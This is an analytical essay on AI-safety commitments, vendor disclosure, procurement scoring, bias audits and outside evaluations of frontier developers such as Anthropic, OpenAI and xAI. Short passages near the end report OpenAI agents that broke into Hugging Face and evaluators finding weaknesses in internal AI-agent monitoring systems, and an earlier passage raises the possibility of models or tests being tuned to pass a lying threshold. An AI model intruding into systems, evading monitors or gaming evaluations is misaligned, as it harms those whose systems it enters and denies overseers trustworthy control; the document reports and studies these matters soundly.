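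Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that a careful developer that paused alone might make the world less safe. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each serve half the market. The careful one causes one serious incident a year per million users and the careless one causes three, so the average is two. If the careful developer pauses and all its users switch, the average rises to three. The pause reduces incidents only if it leads the careless developer, or its regulator, to bring the rate below two.

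If users switched in this way, the careful developer would also lose revenue. Safety and commercial interest would therefore lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from Anthropic's choice which mattered more. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", which is consistent with either motive.

Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Loosening the rules may relieve that pressure and help the company measure capabilities more honestly, but it also means that a bad result has less effect.

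Anthropic replaced some of the old commitments with more disclosure. It now publishes goals that it does not treat as binding, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In November 2026 it announced in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected of future models, it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, calls for security research, closer monitoring and externally reviewed risk reports once that threshold is met, but not an automatic pause.

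xAI kept a numerical limit but did not apply it consistently. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. A later Grok model scored 49%, just under the limit. One such score could easily be chance, but a series of results just below a limit would suggest that a company was tuning its models, or its tests, to pass.

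*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. In Anthropic's February revision, 56 out of 60 did. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening, slightly under half of all the changes were toward less commitment.

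We would expect companies to loosen some commitments as they learned that their early promises were impractical, but learning alone does not explain why they announced these changes less clearly. Zhu checked whether a reader of each company's own account of a revision would learn about each change and its direction. The accounts fell short for 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, OpenAI made its commitment to outside research and government access discretionary in 2025, but none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

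Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding in Zhu's study, and no second person independently checked the results. The models and Zhu often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed much more on the direction of the changes, so the finding about loosening is more reliable than the exact share of changes that companies did not announce.

Both California and the EU Code require developers to justify or explain revisions. The share of changes that companies did not fully identify rose from 60% to 67% after California's law took effect. The comparison covers only eight revisions and gives no sign that disclosure improved, but it doesn't show that the law made disclosure worse. A company can satisfy both rules by describing its changes in general terms. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change, which a marked-up copy of the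 old text would provide. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, in February.

### Disclosure rules for health software

When a government withdraws a disclosure rule, the change can also show what companies stop reporting. From January 2025, a United States rule required vendors of certified health-record software to give users a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supplied, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. These included the tool's purpose, its training data, whether it used characteristics such as race, and how its developer had tested it for accuracy and fairness. Vendors could mark some items as unavailable, including results on data from outside the original source, but users could still see which items were missing.

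In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this disclosure requirement as part of a wider cut in certification rules, arguing that the cuts would save vendors money. It took public comments until February 2026. Cost is a fair objection if hospitals do not read the disclosures, but a vendor that has already tested its tool for fairness saves little by withholding the result.

If vendors kept publishing accuracy figures without the rule but dropped the fairness figures, commercial interest would explain the choice better than cost, since they would already have paid for both tests. If they dropped both, cost and users' lack of interest would explain it equally well. Either way, hospitals that wanted the missing figures would have to ask for them when they bought the software.

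## What buyers ask of AI vendors

A hospital can ask an AI vendor for a fairness figure before it signs a contract, when the vendor is most eager to please. Large buyers put such questions in a request for proposals, which states what they need and how they will choose. Vendors submit written answers, a group of the buyer's staff scores them, and the leading vendors demonstrate their products. The contract with the winning vendor then makes some of its answers binding.

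### How weights decide a purchase

Suppose an employer is choosing between two hiring tools. Its procurement rubric has four criteria, and "responsible AI" covers bias, privacy and similar concerns.

| Criterion | Weight | Vendor X | Vendor Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 40% | 92 | 80 |
| Price | 30% | 80 | 75 |
| Security | 20% | 85 | 85 |
| Responsible AI | 10% | 30 | 90 |
| Weighted total | | 80.8 | 80.5 |

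X's total is 0.4 × 92 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.1 × 30 = 80.8, so X wins despite scoring 30 for responsible AI. Its leads on function and price add 6.3 points to its total, while Y's 60-point lead on responsible AI adds only 6 to Y's. One extra point on function is worth as much as four on responsible AI, so a vendor will work on function first unless those four points take less effort to earn.

A small change in the weights could reverse the result. If the employer raised responsible AI to 11% and shrank the other weights in proportion, Y would win by 80.6 to 80.2. A minimum score has a more dependable effect. If the employer requires at least 60 on every criterion, X loses however well its tool works. X could then win the contract by raising its responsible AI score from 30 to 60, which would bring its total to 83.8, but it would have much less reason to go beyond 60.

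A broad criterion can also hide a bad result. Suppose the responsible AI criterion covers five equally weighted topics, including bias. A vendor that scores zero on bias and 80 on each of the other four averages 64, which clears the minimum. Bias makes up only 2% of the total score, so the employer would need a separate minimum for it.

Private companies rarely publish their rubrics, but an older survey gives some idea of their priorities. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) asked executives at 1,000 companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million which risks were relevant to their own use of AI. Privacy and data governance came first, at 51%, followed by cybersecurity at 47% and reliability at 45%. Only 29% chose discrimination and fairness. The first three can all cost a company money directly, but the executives may also have judged correctly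 that few of their systems made decisions about people. The survey also included some companies that developed AI as well as buying it.

In the same survey, 88% of respondents held the developers of the underlying models responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. In the dispute over the European Code of Practice, large developers put much of the responsibility on deployers instead. A harm can go untested because each side expects the other to test for it.

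### Purchases that skip the scoring

Public buyers are easier to study. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. One procurement specialist showed them how her city had scored an earlier technology purchase. The ten employees listed as evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration.

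Cost was central to many purchasing decisions. Technology staff also checked security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software. These checks suit ordinary software, which either works as intended or visibly fails, but they don't show whether an AI tool is less accurate for some groups of people. The few cities that prioritised privacy tended to have privacy programmes or surveillance laws already. Privacy staff in one of these cities asked vendors whether people had consented to the use of their data for training.

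Sometimes buyers did not ask about a harm because they did not know about it. One participant's team bought a chatbot without discussing false answers with the vendor. Johnson and colleagues heard several accounts of vendors who provided basic information only when a city asked for it. A vendor may have commercial reasons not to raise an awkward subject, but the subject can also go undiscussed because the buyer doesn't know to ask, even if the vendor has nothing to hide.

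Cities had to sign contracts before they could use paywalled products, which made mistakes harder to fix. Several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One city's vendor manager described negotiating over who would pay if someone sued the city for bias. If lawsuits were likely, a vendor that had agreed to pay would have a financial reason to test for bias.

Cities acquire many AI tools without competitive scoring. Employees can buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, accept free or donated ones, or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways. They base this on interviews rather than a count of purchases, and their sample leans towards large cities.

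A city procurement director said spending thresholds are meant to use price to sort purchases by risk. Price is a poor guide to the risks of AI. A hiring tool that costs $100 a month might screen thousands of applicants, while an expensive accounting system might make no judgements about anyone. Better questions in a request for proposals won't help the city assess the hiring tool if its price is too low for the city to issue one.

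Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which could also cover free and inexpensive tools. In one city, no purchase could proceed without the review's approval, and a technology director turned down a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, the reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many deals went ahead with vendors that had not met the city's standards. This contrast fits the theoretical prediction that demanding evidence works best when the buyer can refuse the deal.

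Employees in three interviews said that vendors had refused to break down accuracy by demographic group. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they turned down requests for information. A model's accuracy among women would reveal little about how it works, so intellectual property is a less plausible reason to withhold that figure than to withhold the model's internal workings. Some vendors may have had no such figure to give. A privacy manager whose department did receive performance figures said it could not tell whether they were good.

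### What vendors write when officials ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, wrote the AI FactSheet, a standard set of questions for vendors. San José founded the coalition in November 2023, and by August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies, according to the coalition. Completing the FactSheet is voluntary, but vendors must submit one to join the coalition. Agencies can look for products in the coalition's public registry of completed FactSheets.

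In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials. Two researchers scored the FactSheets on four subjects, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and 3 meant a substantive answer.

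Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for and where they should not be used, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3 for a full answer. On training data, seven scored 3, ten scored 2 and 22 scored 1. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Another said it had used tens of thousands of images but did not say what they showed.

Performance results were just as scarce. 21 FactSheets gave none (the paper also gives the figure as 22), and 18 of those mentioned a measure without a number. Other vendors gave a number but did not describe the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a publicly available dataset, so an official could not easily compare two products. When asked about their responsible AI strategy, many vendors left the space blank, gave a broken link or wrote that their governance work was still "in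 progress".

Some vendors' answers read like advertisements. One promised to "revolutionize government operations", and another answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A department that pays people to write reports would want to know that, but the figure only measures usefulness. A tool can save time and still put false statements in the reports.

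The vendors' staff spoke fairly openly about why they wrote this way. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the company's FactSheet, since the registry might be where a customer first saw the product. The same person worried that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything a vendor told the government. Another saw the company's methods as its competitive edge. Many vendors had built their products on models from companies such as OpenAI and could not describe training data they had never seen. Cost may also matter, since eight of the nine people interviewed worked for firms with 50 or fewer staff.

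These explanations account for the gaps in training data better than they account for the missing performance results. A vendor can test its finished product without knowing how OpenAI trained the model inside it, and an accuracy figure gives a competitor little to copy, though a low one could help the competitor's sales team. Kuehnert and colleagues do not infer motives from what vendors wrote, and some of the firms may never have run a proper test. All the firms chose to take part in a disclosure scheme, so vendors outside it may well disclose less.

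Officials differed in how much they wanted to know about AI products. One said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to hear how the product would solve a problem. Another always thought about training data because of the risks to women and people of colour. Several agencies lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers, and agencies often relied instead on security certificates, which do not cover bias.

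The FactSheet was more useful as the start of a conversation. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The vendor and the agency then worked on the system together. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete, not accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues advise against awarding a quality certificate based on a FactSheet alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trials or tests by the agencies themselves.

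How a buyer scores vague answers can decide who wins a contract. Suppose Vendor X, which scored 30 for responsible AI, replaces its poor results with a page of promises. If the evaluators give the promises 50, X's total rises from 80.8 to 82.8, so X gains by hiding its results. If they keep the same weights but give zero to any answer without evidence, X falls to 77.8 and loses to Y.

### Which harms the templates cover

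The table compares the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents aimed at business customers. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The AIUC-1 entries come from the January 2026 version, as the testing company LatticeFlow restates it in *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*.

| Harm or concern | GovAI FactSheet | AIUC-1 |
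|---|---|---|
| Bias | Several questions, including one about past studies | One of six kinds of harmful output |
| Privacy and security | Data-protection standards and certificates | 16 controls |
| False answers | Yes | Yes, with outside tests every three months |
| Copyright | Whether the training data was legally obtained | Outputs that infringe others' rights |
| Access for disabled people | Yes | No |
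| Weapons and cyberattacks | No | Two controls |
| Energy use | No | No |
| Working conditions of data labellers | No | No |

The FactSheet was written for governments, whose systems often make decisions about residents, and bias features prominently in it. A vendor must say what biases its tool exhibits by characteristics such as race, disability and income, and whether anyone has studied its "disparate impact". But the FactSheet mentions "impacted individuals" only once, in a question about whether they and others can understand the system's results. The vendor must also explain how "the agency and its partners" can report discrimination, though not how a rejected applicant could.

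San José also has its own form, the *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, in which it asks more directly whether the vendor has tested for bias by race, gender and other characteristics, what the testing involved and what it found. A vendor could answer the coalition's question about managing bias by describing its procedures. To answer San José's question properly, the hiring-tool vendor would have to give a result, although it could still choose the most flattering one.

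Security guidance for businesses often concentrates on procedures. For example, *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*, from an industry group called the Cloud Security Alliance, advises companies that build AI applications to have an audit policy approved by senior managers, lawyers and compliance officers, and to review it at least once a year. Following this advice can make a company better organised, but a buyer that asks only whether such a policy exists will not learn how often the product treats someone unfairly.

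AIUC-1 goes further by requiring technical tests. It has 49 controls, or required safeguards, in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Outside testers must check for harmful outputs, false answers and unauthorised actions at least every three months. The certificate lasts a year, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with good governance could obtain one in five to ten weeks.

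The AIUC-1 controls refer to customers throughout. A company needs a plan for harmful outputs that cause "significant customer harm", and another for false answers that cause customers substantial financial loss. It must also test for additional risks that it defines itself. The two controls under "society", on cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, give some protection to people who are not customers, as do the controls on biased outputs and leaks of personal data. But no control covers whether a person can challenge an agent's decision about them.

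The details of the scope could widen this gap. CompliancePoint explains that an agent used only inside a company, with limited access to data, needs to meet fewer controls than one that talks to customers. A recruiter's assistant might look like an internal tool, but its decisions affect people outside the company. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. A buyer may therefore see a certificate for a different product from the one it plans to use.

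AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that lax certificates would cost AIUC money, because it would have to pay for the losses.

AIUC therefore has good reason to look hard for harms that lead to insurance claims, but much less reason to look for harms that nobody reports. If the hiring tool unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants and none of them sues, the insurer pays nothing. AIUC showed the same emphasis in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It suggested classifying AI incidents by consequences such as customer harm, financial loss, service disruption and regulatory breach. A focus on money and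 customers is unsurprising in comments written for financial regulators.

Zeltser writes that a vendor's clearest reason to seek the certificate would be that buyers ask for it. Such demand may also help explain why firms that sell to businesses disclose more than others.

### The federal demand for "unbiased" AI

A large enough customer can create a criterion by itself. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the social agendas that models should not incorporate.

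The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December in a memorandum by its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete. Under the neutrality principle, it must not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies also had to review their existing contracts and had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules.

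OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political neutrality between the order and the memorandum. OpenAI's October test used about 500 prompts on political and cultural topics. Anthropic's November test gave models matching requests from opposing political sides and compared how well they handled each.

The timing suggests that the order had some influence. Two rival vendors published tests for political bias within months of the federal government's announcement that it would refuse models it considered biased. The memorandum came later, but that is consistent with this explanation, because the vendors would have wanted evidence ready before agencies wrote the requirement into contracts.

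But there are other good explanations. People of all political views use chatbots, and many would stop using one that lectured them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 reinforced particular worldviews, so the concern was older than the order. The companies might also have wanted good relations with the administration for reasons unrelated to sales, such as avoiding regulation. Project plans from before July 2025 would show whether the work had already begun. If the companies cited their results in bids for federal contracts, that would support a commercial motive for publishing them, but not necessarily for starting the work.

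In September 2026, Anthropic was still reporting on political neutrality alongside its BBQ scores, so the new test did not simply replace the older kind of bias test.

Agencies wrote the requirement into their purchasing rules during 2026. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) set out the two principles in a letter on its own contracts. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, had released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that contractors may not program a system to favour. The government could test a system and suspend its use until the contractor fixed any problem, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles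 might also have to pay for the system's removal.

These penalties make neutrality a far stronger criterion than anything in the FactSheet, where a vendor can leave a question blank and still appear in the registry. But neutrality is no easier to measure, since two officials could disagree about whether an answer is neutral, and a contractor would have to guess which of them will judge its product.

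The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that the draft covered all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the term. On 17 June the GSA published a revised version limited to large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The revision offered contractors better commercial terms by adding limits on liability and protection for trade secrets, but they would still have to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" according to the two principles (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The revised clause was still a proposal, with comments due by 3 August.

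"Bias" now means different things to different public buyers. San José asks about race and gender, while the federal principles concern ideology. A chatbot could satisfy the federal principles and still give worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect. The principles would not cover a hiring tool that ranked applicants without using a large language model.

The federal rule could even discourage work on the older kind of bias. A vendor that sells to both governments might hesitate to advertise its efforts to close a racial gap, in case a federal official took them for a diversity programme. Because anti-discrimination law still applies, such a vendor would have reason to keep doing the work but stop publishing it. The developer who admitted to playing down bias was interviewed in September 2025, two months after Trump signed the order.

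## Audits and outside evaluations of AI systems

A buyer who doubts a vendor's answers can ask for an audit, but an audit can leave out a harm as easily as a questionnaire can. Suppose someone wants to keep the hiring tool's ratio of 0.6 for Black women out of an auditor's report. Whoever sets the scope can limit the audit to sex and race taken separately. Whoever pays can choose an auditor known for lenient reports. Whoever grants access can withhold applicants' records so that the auditor can't calculate the ratio. If the auditor finds the ratio anyway, whoever controls publication can keep the report private.

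A vendor that commissions its own audit usually holds all four powers. A law can take some of them away, as New York City has tried to do for hiring software.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. An auditor is not independent if it helped to build or use the tool, or if it has a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer or the vendor may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

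The main figure the law requires is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The hiring tool shortlists 30% of Black women and 50% of each other group, so the impact ratio for Black women is 30/50, or 0.6. The law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so the vendor could no longer publish only its two ratios of 0.8.

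The law requires employers to measure and publish bias but sets no minimum ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although American regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

The formula can also miss a bias that the law is meant to cover. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. The auditor can follow the rules without reporting this disparity.

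The required audit doesn't cover age or disability. A tool that rejected everyone over 55 would have good ratios if older applicants were spread evenly across the groups the audit compares. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would do well on every required ratio, though it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants.

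These omissions have practical reasons. The racial and sex categories match those that large American employers already report to the federal government, whereas few employers know which applicants have a disability. Checking predictions of job performance takes months and is hard to do for people the employer never hired. Other laws still forbid discrimination by age and disability. But a vendor that advertises a "bias audit" gains from a narrow definition of bias, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason.

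### How few employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters also read each CV can argue that its tool is exempt. Outsiders cannot see how much weight the recruiters give the tool's ranking, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this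 situation "null compliance".

Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. These results may be accurate for the tools in general, but Wright and colleagues suggest that the pattern may also reflect employers' discretion over whether their tools are covered. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has reason to decide that its tool is exempt. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation and can add up daily, but a discrimination suit based on a published ratio could cost much more. This fits the prediction from Dye's disclosure model that firms with bad results will stay silent when outsiders can't distinguish them from firms that have no results.

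State auditors later found that the city had enforced the law weakly. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints to find violations, but it had received only two about automated hiring tools in about two years. When state auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

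Rejected applicants seldom know that a tool ranked them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that the tools work fairly.

### The audit that HireVue commissioned

Some vendors commissioned audits before New York law required them. HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments to employers, hired mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). In January 2021 HireVue announced the outcome, quoting the auditor's finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

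ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's product, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and argued in *Independent Auditors Are Struggling to Hold AI Companies Accountable* (2021) that it did not support a general claim about HireVue's products. The audit did not cover the company's analysis of applicants' faces or its predictions of employee performance, which had been the main targets of criticism.

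HireVue had an innocent reason to leave facial analysis out of the audit, since it had already begun to drop that feature. Ready-made assessments that many employers share are also a sensible place for an auditor to start. But the scope becomes misleading when a company presents a finding about one use as a finding about its assessments in general. A buyer who saw only HireVue's announcement would not have known which product ORCAA had tested. HireVue also controlled the report and required readers to accept its conditions before downloading it.

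### Whether developers act on outside findings

Developers of the largest AI models face more outside scrutiny than most hiring-tool vendors. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations often choose their own questions and publish without asking permission. But their findings can have little effect if the developer ignores them.

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of a response in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse test results that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Each concerned an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met the team's criteria for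 significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments responded more often. The team documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

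Companies may have fixed problems without responding publicly, and the study cannot show how often they did. If they fixed half of the 154 problems that got no public response, they acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. If they fixed none of them, they acted on only 14%.

Companies have several reasons to fix a problem quietly. If their own testers found it first, they have no reason to credit an outsider. A detailed announcement could help attackers still using the old version of a model, and lawyers may not want the company to admit that the problem existed. An outsider could sometimes repeat the test on the current model to check for a fix, but a newer model may pass for unrelated reasons.

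METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Developers' priorities also influenced which findings the Belfer Center team counted, because the team defined hazards by the companies' safety frameworks, which concern weapons, cyberattacks and similar large-scale harms. An outsider's finding that a model gives worse answers to speakers of a dialect would probably not be among the 179. This choice makes the result harder for companies to dismiss, since they had said these risks mattered, but it also means that the 86% figure does not measure how they respond to findings of bias.

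### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some questions need evidence that only the developer has, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's own AI research. This matters for safety because models could improve faster than people can test and control them. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating this question. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

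METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On METR's main published measure, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

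Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement about whether the true figure is closer to 1.1 or 2.9.

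Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping research methods from rivals protects Anthropic's lead, and it also makes the world safer if faster progress is dangerous. The redactions do not show whether the commercial or the safety reason mattered more.

Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion about rapid progress, which counts in the company's favour. But rapid progress also appeals to investors, and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Allowing this finding to be published is therefore weak evidence that the company would allow one that only hurt its business.

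In November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on the company. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White called the removed information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

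Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers above public safety. Anthropic's stated reason is a weaker basis for refusing this second request, because rivals would learn little from a copy that stayed confidential. Anthropic could still object that committees sometimes leak.

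Anthropic also narrowed METR's scope midway through the work by dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between work on capabilities and work on safety. The check would have directly measured part of how the company divides its effort, which economists' multitask models can only predict. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the matter, so Anthropic was not reacting to a bad finding from METR. But Anthropic could look up the figures itself, and it may have expected them to look bad, lacked time to prepare them, or feared that they would reveal its research plans.

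Inside access can reveal uncertainty that a company's public report omits. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two", which is also accurate, would have told readers more than "less than two".

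In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low and also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The review may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic's own forecasts could have led to it anyway.

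### More access, less to publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 had different terms. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few tests of its own. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. The table compares these reviews with the November assessment.

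| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Company's answers and scores, 10 working days with the model | Could review and edit | METR approved the edited summary |
| Misalignment review, October | Internal risk report only | Could redact or veto | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Research speed, November | Staff, internal data, over eleven weeks on site | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

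The review with the least access had no redactions, and the one with the most access had many. An evaluator who sees less confidential information has less to redact, so the number of redactions is a bad measure of openness. A developer could show an evaluator almost nothing, approve every word, and look more open by that measure than Anthropic did in November.

A developer can also leave evidence out of a report before an evaluator reads it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, so a reader who looked only for redactions would have seen no sign of a problem.

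### The dispute over independence

Developers argue that evaluators need access to run useful tests, and that this access requires confidentiality. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. It expects them to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

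There is good evidence that access affects what outside evaluators can find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that when METR and Redwood investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In March 2026, by contrast, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. An outsider who could only query a finished model could not have found them.

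Anthropic's new arrangement gives evaluators more freedom than the one for the October review. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that the company has given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Critics reply that an evaluator with generous access can still be too close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants face stricter rules, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

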